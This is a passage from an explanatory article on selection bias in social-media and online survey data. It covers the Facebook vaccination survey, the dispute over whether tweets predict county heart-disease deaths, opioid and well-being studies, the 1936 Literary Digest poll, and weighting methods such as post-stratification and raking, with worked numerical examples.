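Education explains part of the Facebook survey's error. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education were 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after the survey's own weighting, which did not use education. In the Household Pulse, 39% of that group had received a vaccine, compared with 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. Applying the Pulse's vaccination rates to the education mix of the Facebook sample, and then to that of the population, gives estimates about 3 points apart, while the Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points. The Household Pulse weighted for education and race, but its estimate was still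 more than 10 points too high in May.

The rest of the error must come from differences that those demographic groups don't capture, or from the answers themselves. Bradley and colleagues suggest politics and rural residence, which neither large survey weighted for. They also tested Axios–Ipsos with only the age and gender weights that the Facebook survey used. Its error in one March round rose by a point, to 2 points, so its advantage came mostly from how Ipsos recruited people. Leaving out the 21 respondents who had no internet access of their own raised the vaccination estimate by half a point.

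Smaller surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team examined also missed the CDC figure. A later German study, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, and half of the surveys were off by 9.8 points or more.

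### How a fixed skew produces a growing error

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, respond to an earlier draft of the study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination. But they designed it to detect changes and compare places, and they argue that a steady bias does little harm to either use.

The error in the survey's vaccination estimate grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. This could happen without any change in who answered the survey. Suppose that half of the population is in group 1 and half in group 2. People in group 2 are half as likely to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so group 1 makes up 80% of the respondents. When 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When those shares reach 80% and 40%, the true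 rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though response rates in both groups stay the same.

In this model, the survey's figure is always 1.2 times the true rate, so anyone who knew that ratio could remove the error. The same is true of County A if illness doubles in both age groups. The gap between users and residents also doubles, from 5.3 to 10.7 points, but multiplying the users' rate by 1.32 gives the correct answer both before and after. Ridge regression could make this correction because it fits multipliers, whereas adding 5.3 points would correct only about half the gap after illness doubles.

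The real data look much like the model. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) followed the Facebook survey from early February to mid-May 2021. The CDC's adult vaccination figure rose from 15.6% to 61.9%, while the survey's rose from 20.7% to 76.9%. The survey's estimate therefore rose about 1.2 points for each point of real increase.

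Yang and colleagues then calculated the effective sample size separately for each kind of question. It was typically 15 for the level of vaccination, but it was 10,113 for the change from one week to the next, because most of the bias was in both weeks' figures and cancelled out. That result supports the survey's designers, but the remaining error is more serious than the effective sample size suggests. Its median was 0.7 points a week, when vaccination was rising by about 3.5 points a week. The errors were also mostly in the same direction, so they added up. Bradley and colleagues therefore object that the survey overstated the trend as well as the level.

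The multiplier is only useful to a researcher studying many counties if it is the same in all of them. Reinhart and Tibshirani plotted the survey against the CDC figures for each state and found nearly straight lines for the first few months, but with different slopes. Their model predicts different slopes if the size of the two groups, or their willingness to respond, varies by state. The slopes flattened in April and May. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest this may be because some hesitant people became willing both to get a vaccine and to answer surveys, or because the CDC figures had begun to include children aged 12 and over, whom the survey left out.

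The German surveys fit the two-group model less well. In that model the error grows but never changes sign. Yet seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 gave figures that were too low, with a typical error of only 2.6 points, while most of the significant errors across all 34 surveys were overestimates. Perhaps the people who had early access to vaccines in Germany were unlikely to answer surveys, and those who chose vaccination later were likely to. But the early and late figures come from different surveys, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

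Another objection is that some unvaccinated people may have told the Facebook survey that they had received a vaccine. Axios–Ipsos instead asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that people found it easier to be honest when they could at least say that a relative had been vaccinated. No experiment compared the two wordings. If they are right, part of the 17 points comes from misreporting rather than from who was in the sample. The value of ρ that Bradley and colleagues calculated would then measure total error, as they acknowledge.

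The same survey did far worse in India. It received about 25,000 responses a week there, but Yang and colleagues found that it overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, which gave it a typical effective sample size of 2. After weighting, 74% of its respondents had been to college, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Yet ρ was only about half as large as in the United States (0.0038 against 0.0073). The error was larger because the survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population, which made √[(1 − f) ÷ f] 213 in India, compared with 33 in the United States. A small ρ can therefore accompany a large error, so ρ is a poor basis for comparing data sources that cover different shares of their populations.

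### How a high correlation hides an error in level

The Facebook survey's state rankings became more accurate during the spring of 2021, but its estimates did not. Bradley and colleagues compared its rankings with the CDC's using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of states in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The correlation rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, which means the survey put about 66% of pairs in the right order in March and 89% in May. In both months, its state figures were on average at least 16 points too high.

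A little algebra shows how this can happen. Write each place's estimate as

estimate = true rate + b + e

where b is the error that all places share, which leaves a correlation unchanged, and e is the part that varies from place to place. If e is unrelated to the true rate, Pearson's r between the estimates and the truth is

r = σ_true ÷ √(σ_true² + σ_e²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true rates across places and σ_e is the standard deviation of e. Suppose that the skew varies between places by 3 points (σ_e = 3). If the true rates vary by 6 points, r is .89. If they vary by only 1.5 points, r is .45, although the estimates are exactly as far from the truth as before. In both cases b could be 0 or 17.

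Reinhart and Tibshirani explain the survey's poor rankings in March in much the same way: nearly all states then had vaccination rates between 20% and 40%. They simulated random samples of Americans and found that even 20,000 people would, on average, barely have achieved a rank correlation of 0.5 with the CDC's figures. Matching the Facebook survey's ranking on 27 March would have taken nearly 4,000 randomly chosen people. By the summer, when the states' rates had moved further apart, it would have taken 15,000 to 20,000. Yet that spring, the survey measured the national rate only about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

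Fitting a supervised model to the official levels removes the shared error, b, from its training counties. The error that varies between counties remains, and a correlation can hide that too if the badly skewed counties are a minority. Suppose one county in ten resembles County C, with a prediction 4.5 points too low, and the model predicts the other nine perfectly. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, r is still .97. A health department in one of the C-like counties could not use that figure to estimate its own error. The shared error can also return when someone applies the model to a year, country or platform it was not fitted to.

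### Counties with few users

The errors so far would exist even if a county had unlimited users of the same kind. Small samples add random noise. With 100 users, the minimum for the County Tweet Lexical Bank, the measured rate for County A would typically miss the users' true 16.7% by 3.7 points in one direction or the other. With 10,000 users it would miss by about 0.4. The expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

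expected squared error = (error from the skew)² + (variance from chance)

In County A the two are equal at about 50 users. Beyond that, recruiting more users of the same kind reduces the smaller part.

Noise in a model's inputs also distorts what the model learns. Suppose that a word's frequency predicts poor health, and that chance accounts for half of the variance in its measured frequency across counties. In a regression on that word alone, the fitted slope will on average be half of what it should be, because

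fitted slope = true slope × (true variance ÷ total variance)

A model trained on large and small counties together then has a slope that is too shallow for the large counties and too steep for the small ones.

Researchers can drop small counties or, as Iacus and Porro (2025) did in *Two Americas of Well-Being*, give them less influence. They used a language model to score 2.6 billion geolocated tweets for expressions of happiness and life satisfaction, producing average scores for almost every US county. When they related these scores to income, politics and rurality, they weighted each county by the precision of its average. Precision rose with population (r = .70 between log precision and log population), so the results mostly reflect populous counties.

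Such weights account for noise but not skew. If County C had a million adults, its average would be extremely precise and would get a heavy weight in the analysis, even though it would still be nearly 10 points from the true value. Iacus and Porro avoid this problem by limiting their conclusions to "the population of geolocated tweets" and not claiming to describe all residents.

### When the users change after training

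Researchers often fit a model to users from one period and apply it to users from another. Suppose that half of County A's young users leave for a newer platform, so that 15% of young residents and 10% of older residents still use the original one. Half of the users are now young, and the rate of poor health among users rises from 16.7% to 20%. The model still adds 5.3 points and predicts 25.3%, so poor health appears to have risen by more than 3 points although nobody's health has changed.

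Changes in a user base after training are one form of drift. The partisan swing among people who post on X between 2020 and 2024 was much larger than the one in this example. The best-known case of predictions failing over time involved Google's search data. Bradley and colleagues mention that in February 2013, a prediction based on these data was more than twice the number of flu-like illnesses the CDC reported. A change in who was searching could explain such an error, but so could the same people searching for different things.

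The mix of users can also drift within hours. In *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey*, Diaz, Gamon and colleagues (2016) studied every tweet from the 2012 US election cycle, together with searches for "Obama" or "Romney" by members of a panel of 267,518 internet users. The mix of people taking part changed from day to day and even from hour to hour, most of all around major events, when a fast estimate would be most useful. Diaz and colleagues recommend following the same users over time, as a survey panel does. People who join only for a debate would then no longer look like a change in public opinion, although regular users can still fall silent.

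Researchers can refit the model where official figures continue to be published. *Demographic research with non-representative internet data* recommends calibrating online data against reliable statistics when they exist, and otherwise using difference in differences, which subtracts the change in one place from the change in another over the same period. This removes any skew that stays fixed in each place and any drift that affects both places equally.

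The method works when comparing Counties A and B. When half of the young users leave in each county, the users' rate rises by 3.3 points in both, so the difference is zero, as it should be. In County C, losing half of the young users raises the rate by only 1.8 points, from 12.2% to 14%, because there were so few older users to begin with. Comparing A with C would therefore suggest that health in A had worsened by 1.5 points relative to C, even though both counties lost the same proportion of their young users.

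### When the outcome changes who posts

In the examples so far, age determines who uses the platform, and health matters only because it varies with age. Health can also affect posting directly. Suppose that young and older people in County A are equally likely to have accounts, but that people in poor health are half as likely to post as people in good health. The rate of poor health among those who post is then

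(0.22 × 0.5) ÷ (0.22 × 0.5 + 0.78) = 12.4%

This error is larger than the original one and much harder to notice. About 43% of the people posting are young, compared with 40% of all adults, so the sample looks nearly representative by age. Adjusting for age would raise the estimate only to 12.7%.

Bradley and colleagues describe this kind of response with a logistic model:

log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = α + βY

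Here p is a person's chance of being in the data, and Y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not. The constant α sets how many people respond overall. If β is 0, the outcome doesn't affect who responds, and if β is negative, people with the outcome are less likely to respond. In one deliberately extreme example, two samples each contain 1% of the population. β is 0 in the first sample and −4.84 in the second, which divides the odds of responding by about 126. The expected squared error is more than 600 times larger in the second sample, but someone who knew only the number of responses couldn't tell which sample was more accurate.

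A supervised model can correct for sick people posting less if the difference is the same in every county and every year. This is harder when the difference depends on how bad conditions are. Suppose people in poor health in County A normally post as much as anyone else, so the rate of poor health among those who post matches the county's true rate of 22%. Then a crisis raises the true rate to 30%, and people in poor health begin to post half as often. The rate among those who post falls to 17.6%, so the model's estimate of poor health falls even though the true rate has risen.

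Events can also have the opposite effect, by prompting people who are not affected to write about them. In the 2012 data, Diaz and colleagues found that during major events Twitter users shifted from sharing links and other content to commenting on what was happening. A similar shift during an outbreak would add many posts about illness by healthy people to the data. Correcting for who is posting would not help, because the same users could have been posting about something else the week before.

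## How well do the predictions match official statistics?

Heart disease mostly kills older people, few of whom use Twitter, so it is a hard test of predictions from tweets. *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (Eichstaedt, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) nevertheless found that tweets predicted the heart disease death rates of US counties slightly better than ten standard risk factors did. Later studies report higher accuracy for other outcomes, but most of the doubts that apply to them also appear in a detailed critique of the 2015 paper and a detailed reply to that critique.

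### Tweets against ten risk factors

The team started with 826 million tweets from June 2009 to March 2010 and matched 148 million of them to counties, using the locations in people's profiles. They kept the 1,347 counties that had at least 50,000 tweeted words and complete official figures, where more than 88% of Americans live. They then predicted each county's death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, in which deposits build up in the arteries that supply the heart. The CDC adjusts these rates to what they would be if every county had the same age mix, so a model can't succeed just by identifying counties with many older residents.

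Predictions from a ridge regression on the words, phrases and topics in tweets correlated with the official rates at r = .42 in counties not used to fit the model. A second model reached r = .36 using ten risk factors instead: income, education, the percentages of residents who were Black, Hispanic, married or female, and the rates of smoking, diabetes, obesity and high blood pressure. A model combining the tweets with the ten factors also reached r = .42.

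No single kind of language was nearly that accurate a predictor. Counties where people used more angry words had more deaths, but the correlation was only .17. The strongest topic, made up largely of swear words, reached .27. Topics about boredom and tiredness also correlated with more deaths, while topics about skilled work, opportunities and goals correlated with fewer.

"The people tweeting are not the people dying," the team acknowledge. They suggest that younger adults' tweets reflect conditions that everyone in a county shares, such as its economy, physical surroundings and how stressful it is to live there. They also cite research in which a community's characteristics, such as how much its members trust and help each other, predicted health separately from residents' individual characteristics.

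If this is right, the users can differ from the people who die as long as they live in the same conditions. That seems reasonable for a factory town, where a plant closure affects both young and old, but less convincing for a college town, where students may have little to do with the local economy.

Eichstaedt and colleagues conclude from the model's accuracy that tweets contain as much unbiased information about heart disease as the ten representative measures do. That conclusion can only apply to the counties they tested. The 1,796 counties they left out had a median population of about 13,000, compared with 78,000 for those they kept. Where figures were available, the excluded counties were also poorer and less educated, and had death rates nearly half a standard deviation higher.

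### Brown and Coyne's objections

Brown and Coyne (2018), in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?*, reanalyzed the study's public data. They reproduced the predictions but doubted that these had anything to do with the psychology of communities.

Some of Brown and Coyne's objections concern who is in the data. By their count, the original team could place only 16% of the tweets in a county (the study's own totals give about 18%). People who leave the location field blank might be more or less hostile than people who fill it in. A few heavy users can also dominate the data from a small county. One common swear word and its variants appeared nine times in the tweets from Jefferson County, Washington, and 9,271 times in those from Montgomery County, New York, which has less than twice as many residents. Brown and Coyne suspect that a handful of angry people were responsible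 for most of the Montgomery County uses. Averaging over users, a method Giorgi and colleagues introduced later, would have limited the influence of such heavy users.

The choice of counties may also have skewed the results. The CDC database releases a county's death rate only if the county had at least ten such deaths a year, so a small county is included only if its rate is high. The study included Plumas County, California, which had 25 deaths over two years among 20,000 people, but not McKinley County, New Mexico, which had 17 among 71,000.

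They also question whether a county is a community at all. In 2010, county populations ranged from 82 people to 9.8 million. Manhattan, a single county, contains both the Upper East Side and Harlem. The research on communities and health that the original team cited mostly used areas of 5,000 to 9,000 people. This is a problem for the idea of shared conditions, since a young person tweeting from one end of Manhattan may share very little with an older person dying at the other.

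Brown and Coyne's critique tested the word associations against suicide instead of heart disease. They reasoned that if tweets reveal a community's state of mind, they should predict suicide at least as well as a disease that takes decades to develop. In the 741 counties with enough suicides for the CDC to publish a rate, the associations mostly reversed. Counties with more angry words in their tweets had lower suicide rates (r = −.17). Rates were higher in counties with more tweets about friends and family (r = .18) or creeks and hiking (r = .21), and lower in those with more tweets about baseball (r = −.32) or heavy drinking (r = −.25).

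They also divided the original counties into a northern and a southern half. After controlling for income and education, angry words were associated with more heart-disease deaths in the north (r = .24) but not in the south (r = −.02). Words for positive emotions were associated with fewer deaths in the north (r = −.17) and slightly more in the south (r = .08). This is arguably a bigger problem than the suicide result, because a supervised model depends on words having much the same relationship with the outcome everywhere. However, the full model used thousands of words and topics, some of which may have been more consistent across regions than the word lists.

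The official figures also have problems. Recorded death rates from this form of heart disease ranged from 13 per 100,000 in East Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to 185 in Richmond County, New York (Staten Island), a 14-fold difference, compared with about threefold for cancer. Differences in health can hardly explain all of it, and Brown and Coyne suggest that doctors in some places are more inclined to list this cause on death certificates. The county figures for smoking, diabetes, obesity and blood pressure were also estimates that a statistical model derived from state-level data. The ten risk factors might have predicted deaths better if anyone had measured those four directly in each county.

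The advantage of tweets was small in practice. The critique's figures imply that the counties' death rates had a standard deviation of about 20 per 100,000, so guessing the average for every county would typically be off by about 20. The typical error is a little under 19 at r = .36 and about 18 at r = .42. The difference between the two models was only just statistically significant (p = .049). With 1,347 counties, a real difference would usually give a much smaller p-value, so Brown and Coyne consider this result closer to evidence that there was no difference.

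In 2018, Giorgi and colleagues reported a much higher correlation of .75 for heart disease, but the two figures are hard to compare. Death rates in the later study varied more than twice as much between counties as in the earlier study, so they probably covered a wider range of heart conditions. The later study also used more than ten times as many tweets.

### Eichstaedt's reply

Eichstaedt was one of the critique's reviewers for *PeerJ*, which published the exchange. The draft under review was titled "No Evidence That Twitter Language Reliably Predicts Heart Disease", but the published title is a question. In *Response to Rebuttal Letter*, Eichstaedt objects that the draft title was "simply false" because the critique had itself reproduced the predictions.

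The main argument of the reply is that bots, misplaced tweets, people who move house and unrepresentative users add noise, which makes it harder to predict the death rate of a county that was not in the model's training data. The predictions reached a correlation of .42 despite this noise. On this view, the problems Brown and Coyne listed explain why the accuracy was no higher, but they don't give reason to disbelieve it.

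Eichstaedt also argues that suicide was a poor comparison. Across counties, suicide rates are unrelated to heart-disease deaths. They are higher in rural areas and at high elevations, and two earlier studies found a correlation with elevation of about .5. When Eichstaedt's team controlled for elevation and rural population, the correlations between the word lists and suicide were no longer significant, while those with heart disease hardly changed. The team then tried a survey measure, the number of days a month people said their mental health was poor. Its correlations with the word lists were similar in direction and size to those for heart disease.

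Brown and Coyne, who had never claimed that tweets predict suicide, replied that if a couple of extra variables could remove the correlations with suicide, other variables might remove the ones with heart disease. Eichstaedt invited them to try, since they had the data and the code. Brown and Coyne answered that some obvious candidates, such as access to good healthcare, are hard to measure by county.

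The suicide comparison looks weak after this exchange, but the argument about noise is only partly right. Random errors lower a model's accuracy on new counties, but errors that follow the same regional pattern as the tweets can raise it. If doctors in New York State often certify deaths as atherosclerotic heart disease, and people there often tweet about the Yankees, the model will associate "Yankees" with a high death rate. The team assigned counties to the test groups at random, so the model is fitted on some New York counties and tested on others. Its predictions for the test counties will be good, even though this association has nothing to do with anger or stress. The link between low suicide rates and a baseball topic that included the word "Yankees" probably arose in a similar way.

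A stricter test would leave out whole states or regions, which could make a large difference. When den Nijs and colleagues tested their models of phone-location data on cities they had left out, accuracy fell considerably in half of them.

### How "love" can predict unhappiness

Both sides of the dispute found that a word list's result could depend on a single word. Eichstaedt and colleagues had removed "love" from their list of words about positive relationships because it was associated with more deaths rather than fewer. In a sample of tweets, people seemed to use the word mostly about things, not other people. When Brown and Coyne then removed "hate" from the list for negative relationships, that list's correlation with deaths, controlling for income and education, fell from .11 to zero.

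The words "lol", "love" and "good" caused similar errors in the word-list estimates that Jaidka and colleagues compared with Gallup's well-being survey. A better sample of people would not have fixed these errors, because they came from how well-being was measured.

Data on individuals support this. The team also had the Facebook posts of 2,321 people who had answered Gallup's questions, and those who used more of LIWC's positive words had slightly higher well-being (r = .04). The words were a very poor measure of a person's well-being, but the correlation had the right sign. The sign reversed across counties because the misleading words were more common in the South and in poorer places, where people reported lower well-being. Even a perfectly representative sample of a poor southern county would presumably contain a lot of "lol", which would explain why reweighting the samples to match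 the census made so little difference.

Some negative words misled in the opposite direction. Counties where people wrote "frustrating", "embarrassing" or "dangerous" more often tended to be happier, probably because older and better-educated people use these words more. The trained models could account for this because they don't rely on what a word is supposed to mean. In these models, "taxes" and "mortgages" predict a contented county, since people with houses and good incomes write about them.

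Jaidka and colleagues ran several checks to see whether the trained models measure contentment or money. Controlling for age, gender and race changed the results only slightly. Comparing counties only with others in the same state left the pattern unchanged, so regional vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. But controlling for income and education removed most of the association between language and well-being, although some of the trained models still captured a little of the variation in happiness.

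An index of income and education by itself correlated with life satisfaction at r = .59. The census publishes both figures for every county, so a researcher could come close to the accuracy of the best language model (up to r = .64) without using tweets.

A model the team fitted to tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted well-being in 2015 and 2016 almost as well as in the earlier years. This suggests that the vocabulary had not gone out of date, but the evidence would be stronger if the ranking of counties had changed much in three years. That seems unlikely, because well-being is so closely tied to income.

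### Do tweets add anything to census and survey figures?

These results may mean that tweets contain information about how people in a county feel, and that the unrepresentative sample preserves enough of it to predict health and well-being. Or they may mean that the model mainly detects what kind of place a county is, especially how rich and educated its residents are. The two sides in the heart-disease dispute disagree about this less than their tone suggests. Eichstaedt accepts that the tweets largely overlap with the standard risk factors, especially income and education, and calls the language a "marker" for them.

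The best evidence that tweets add predictive information comes from opioid deaths. *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media* compares tweets with age, race, rurality, income, education, unemployment, health insurance, the supply of doctors, and survey answers about life satisfaction, emotions, depression and physical pain. The table shows its results beside those for heart disease. Each figure is the correlation between predicted and official values in counties not used to fit the models.

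| Outcome | Tweets alone | Other variables alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease deaths | .42 | .36 | .42 |
| Opioid deaths, main analysis | .65 | .52 | .68 |
| Opioid deaths, 2013–2019 | .59 | .53 | .63 |
| Change in opioid deaths since 2010–2012 | .53 | .51 | .54 |

In the main analysis of opioid deaths, the other variables explain about 27% of the variation between counties (the square of .52), and adding tweets raises this to 46%. Tweets alone explain 42%, so adding the other variables to tweets raises the share by only 4 percentage points. The average error was 8.5 deaths per 100,000 people without tweets and 7.1 with them. For heart disease, adding tweets to the ten risk factors raises the share of variation explained by about 5 percentage points.

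The 19-point gain is large, and it means that the opioid model captured more than income and education. The most predictive words weren't about drugs. Counties with more deaths had more tweets about sadness, hopelessness, boredom and long hours at work, while counties with fewer deaths had more about travel, leisure and learning. The researchers connect this to theories that the epidemic is partly due to economic decline and despair.

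Another explanation is geography, because the other variables include no measure of region or of the local drug supply. The researchers point out that heroin and synthetic opioids may have spread to different counties at different times. Any word typical of an area where synthetic opioids arrived early would improve the predictions, even if it had nothing to do with despair.

The last row of the table shows how well data from 2010–2012, when heroin deaths were rising, predicted the change in death rates by 2013–2019, when synthetic opioids took over. Tweets predicted this change at r = .53, while income and education had almost no correlation with it (.01 and −.02). This is evidence that the model picks up more than how rich and educated a county is. But the other variables predicted the change nearly as well (r = .51), and adding tweets to them explained only about 3 percentage points more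 of the variation. The single variable most closely related to the change was the share of residents with health insurance (r = −.36).

Probably no one could have made this prediction in 2012. Training a model to relate early tweets to later deaths requires the later death rates of at least some counties, and those did not exist yet.

These results fit a broad version of the second reading. The models seem to draw on what kind of place a county is, including its region, economy and perhaps mood, as well as its income and education. This would also explain why an unrepresentative sample weakens the correlations relatively little. Young people's tweets can show that a county is poor, rural or in Appalachia, even if those young people are unlike most of their neighbours. But relying on this kind of information also makes the models less useful in the United States, where other sources already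 supply much of it.

### Tracking changes from week to week

A county's income and education barely change from one week to the next, so they can't explain weekly changes in depression and anxiety. If estimates from tweets track those changes, the tweets must contain information beyond income and education. Mangalik and colleagues tested this with tweets posted in 2019 and 2020. They took word weights developed in earlier research on Facebook posts, removed the words that people used differently on Twitter, and scored each user's tweets for depression and anxiety each week. Unlike the trained models for life satisfaction, theirs was not trained on any county survey.

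The researchers compared the scores with a Gallup survey that asked people about sadness and worry during the pandemic. Their method removed lasting differences between counties, so the agreement could not come merely from some counties always being gloomier than others in both sources. The scores and the survey answers still moved together, both within individual counties and, more strongly, across the nation. For example, both the depression score and reported sadness rose after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020.

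National weekly averages correlated at r = .67 for anxiety and worry but only .34 for depression and sadness. (The paper gives the same two numbers for a separate comparison based on county health, income and voting figures, so one pair may be a mistake.) The survey ran for 22 weeks. Two unrelated series of that length would show a correlation of .34 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in eight, so the result for anxiety is much more convincing.

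The evidence for individual counties is also weaker than it looks. Removing lasting differences between counties leaves in shocks that affect all of them at once, and 2020 had several. If anxiety rose everywhere in March, the tweets and survey answers from any one county would agree even if the tweets contained no information specific to that county. A more direct test would be to check whether tweets predict which counties had a larger rise in anxiety than the country as a whole.

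Mangalik and colleagues also report that their scores correlated more strongly with counties' health and socioeconomic status than Gallup's answers did. They take this as support for the scores, because mental health should be related to both. But a score that mostly reflected how poor a county was would show the same pattern. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether people who use depressive language would meet the criteria for a diagnosis. Someone who writes about grief and anger after a killing, for example, may not be depressed.

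### Well-being scores that describe only the users

Some recent studies avoid part of the problem by making a smaller claim. Iacus and Porro, for instance, describe only people who post geolocated tweets. They found that tweets from rural counties expressed more satisfaction with life, while those from urban counties expressed more happiness. Their main evidence that the scores are valid is that they matched theory during the pandemic, when happiness fell sharply but life satisfaction did not.

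They argue that selection bias could overturn their main findings only if it differed between groups of counties in a way related to well-being. That is correct, but such a difference is plausible. People in rural areas were much less likely to post tweets with a location, so those who did may have been less typical of their area than urban users were of theirs. Some rural scores also come from very little text. Lafayette County, Wisconsin, for example, had 244 tweets in 2018.

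The scores may not mean the same thing in every place or year. In some of the poorest, mostly Black counties of the Deep South, Iacus and Porro suspect that the scores reflect group identity and political division more than how satisfied people are. Across all counties, the correlation between the life-satisfaction and happiness scores fell from .81 in 2014 to .44 in 2022. The two feelings themselves may have become less closely related, but the platform's users also changed during those years.

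Iacus, Porro and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Left Behind?*, applied the same approach to more than 1,200 regions in 28 European countries. They, too, state that their scores are not population estimates. The relationship they found between poverty and happiness in tweets varied with the comparison. When they compared regions across countries, those with more poverty had happier tweets. There was no clear relationship among regions of the same country. When poverty rose within a region, its tweets became slightly less happy. Countries differ in language and in how openly people express their feelings, which could produce the first result even if poverty makes people unhappy everywhere. Most of the US studies compare places at a single time, so regional habits of speech could similarly affect their results.

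Iacus and colleagues worry more about a skew in who tweets that changes with local conditions than about a steady one. When a factory closes, for example, the young graduates who tweeted most may move away to find work. The region's tweets could then become gloomier even if nobody who stayed felt any worse.

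## How do survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample?

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, mailed mock ballots to about 10 million people and got nearly 2.4 million back. Franklin Roosevelt received 41% of these votes, but he won 61% in the presidential election a few days later. A random sample of 2.4 million would have had a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

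Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, concludes that the poll failed mainly because most Roosevelt supporters never returned their ballots. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured people with money. Lusinchi used a May 1937 Gallup poll that had asked people how they voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot, and whether they had sent it in. Even voters with telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt.

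Survey researchers try to correct for the people missing from a sample, usually by counting some respondents more heavily than others. Recruiting more respondents in the same way would not fix the imbalance.

### Weighting groups to match the population

The simplest correction is post-stratification. Researchers divide the sample into groups, such as age bands, and give everyone in a group the same correction weight:

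weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

In the invented County A, young people are 40% of adults but two-thirds of the platform's users, so each young user gets a weight of 0.6. Older people are 60% of adults and a third of users, so each gets a weight of 1.8. Ten percent of the young users and 30% of the older ones are in poor health, which makes the weighted rate

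(⅔ × 0.6 × 10%) + (⅓ × 1.8 × 30%) = 4% + 18% = 22%

This is the county's true rate. Without weights the estimate was 16.7%.

The weights work here because older users in County A are exactly as healthy as older residents in general. Suppose instead that only 20% of older users are in poor health, compared with 30% of all older residents, perhaps because very sick people rarely go online. The weighted estimate is then 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%, which is 6 points too low. This is slightly better than the unweighted estimate of 13.3%, but weighting can only make the existing older users count for more, so it can't make up for the sick older residents who never joined.

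Post-stratification assumes that, within each group, people in the sample have the same outcomes on average as people outside it. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) call this assumption invariance in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*. They also assume overlap, which means that every kind of person in the population has some chance of appearing in the sample. Overlap fails if, for example, nobody over 80 uses a platform, because researchers then have no one in that age group whose weight they can increase.

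When invariance fails, weighting can make an estimate worse. For example, older people might join the platform mainly for its patient support groups, so that 46% of older users are in poor health. The sample then has too few older people, but those it has are sicker than older people in the community. These two errors happen to cancel, so the unweighted rate of 22% is correct. Weighting by age corrects only the first error and raises the estimate to 31.6%.

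Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by using narrower groups. A 70-year-old graduate who uses the platform is probably more like other 70-year-old graduates than like 70-year-olds in general. The most useful traits to add are related to both the outcome and whether someone is in the sample. Basic demographics may not be enough. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the bias, because those traits did not explain enough of the vote.

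The *Digest*'s ballots also asked how people had voted in 1932, which is a better trait to weight by than any of these. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, describe how the magazine could have used the answers. Of the respondents who reported a 1932 vote, 50.7% said they had voted Republican, but Republicans won only 39.7% of the actual vote. To match that result, past Republican voters get a weight of 0.78 and past Democratic voters get a weight of 1.20. Applied state by state, the weights switch ten states to Roosevelt and put him narrowly ahead, with 276 of the 531 electoral votes.

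Roosevelt actually won 523 electoral votes. The weighted national vote is about even, so the correction removed roughly half of the error in his share. The rest presumably arose within the groups. Among people who had voted Democratic in 1932, those who now preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, may have been more eager to return their ballots than those staying with Roosevelt. Some respondents may also have misremembered or misreported their earlier vote.

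### Raking when the full table is missing

Narrower groups require more detailed population figures. To weight by age and education together, a researcher needs to know how many young graduates live in the county, not just how many young people and how many graduates. Giorgi and colleagues point out that such joint figures are rarely available for combinations of more than two or three traits. Narrower groups also contain fewer users. The team's census categories for age, gender, income and education make 440 possible combinations, but a county could enter their dataset with 100 users, too few to fill most of them.

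One shortcut is to assume the traits are unrelated. If 40% of a county's adults are young and 20% have degrees, young graduates would be 8% of adults. That estimate is wrong wherever young adults are more or less likely than older adults to have a degree.

Raking uses only the separate population totals for each characteristic, such as age and education. Researchers weight the sample to match the population's ages, then adjust those weights to match its education levels. The second step usually disturbs the age totals, so they repeat both steps until the sample matches both sets of totals.

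Suppose 300 people in a county use a platform. Two-thirds of them are young and a third have degrees, but 40% of the county's adults are young and 20% have degrees. The weighted sample should therefore contain 120 young people and 60 graduates.

| Step | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | All young (target 120) | All with degrees (target 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
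| Unweighted users | 50 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| Round 1, match age | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Round 1, match education | 15 | 120 | 45 | 120 | 135 | 60 |
| Round 2, match age | 13.3 | 106.7 | 49.1 | 130.9 | 120 | 62.4 |
| Round 2, match education | 12.8 | 107.8 | 47.2 | 132.2 | 120.6 | 60 |

In round 1, matching age multiplies young people's weights by 0.6 and older people's by 1.8. The weighted number of graduates is then 120, twice the target, so matching education halves graduates' weights and multiplies everyone else's by 1⅓. After two rounds, the weighted number of young people is within one of its target. An older user without a degree now has a weight of about 2.6, and a young graduate has a weight of about 0.26.

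Raking keeps the sample's link between age and education. Young users in this sample were less likely than older users to have degrees, and that remains true after weighting even if it is not true of the county. This error matters only if traits have a combined effect beyond their separate effects, for example if a degree protects older people's health much more than young people's.

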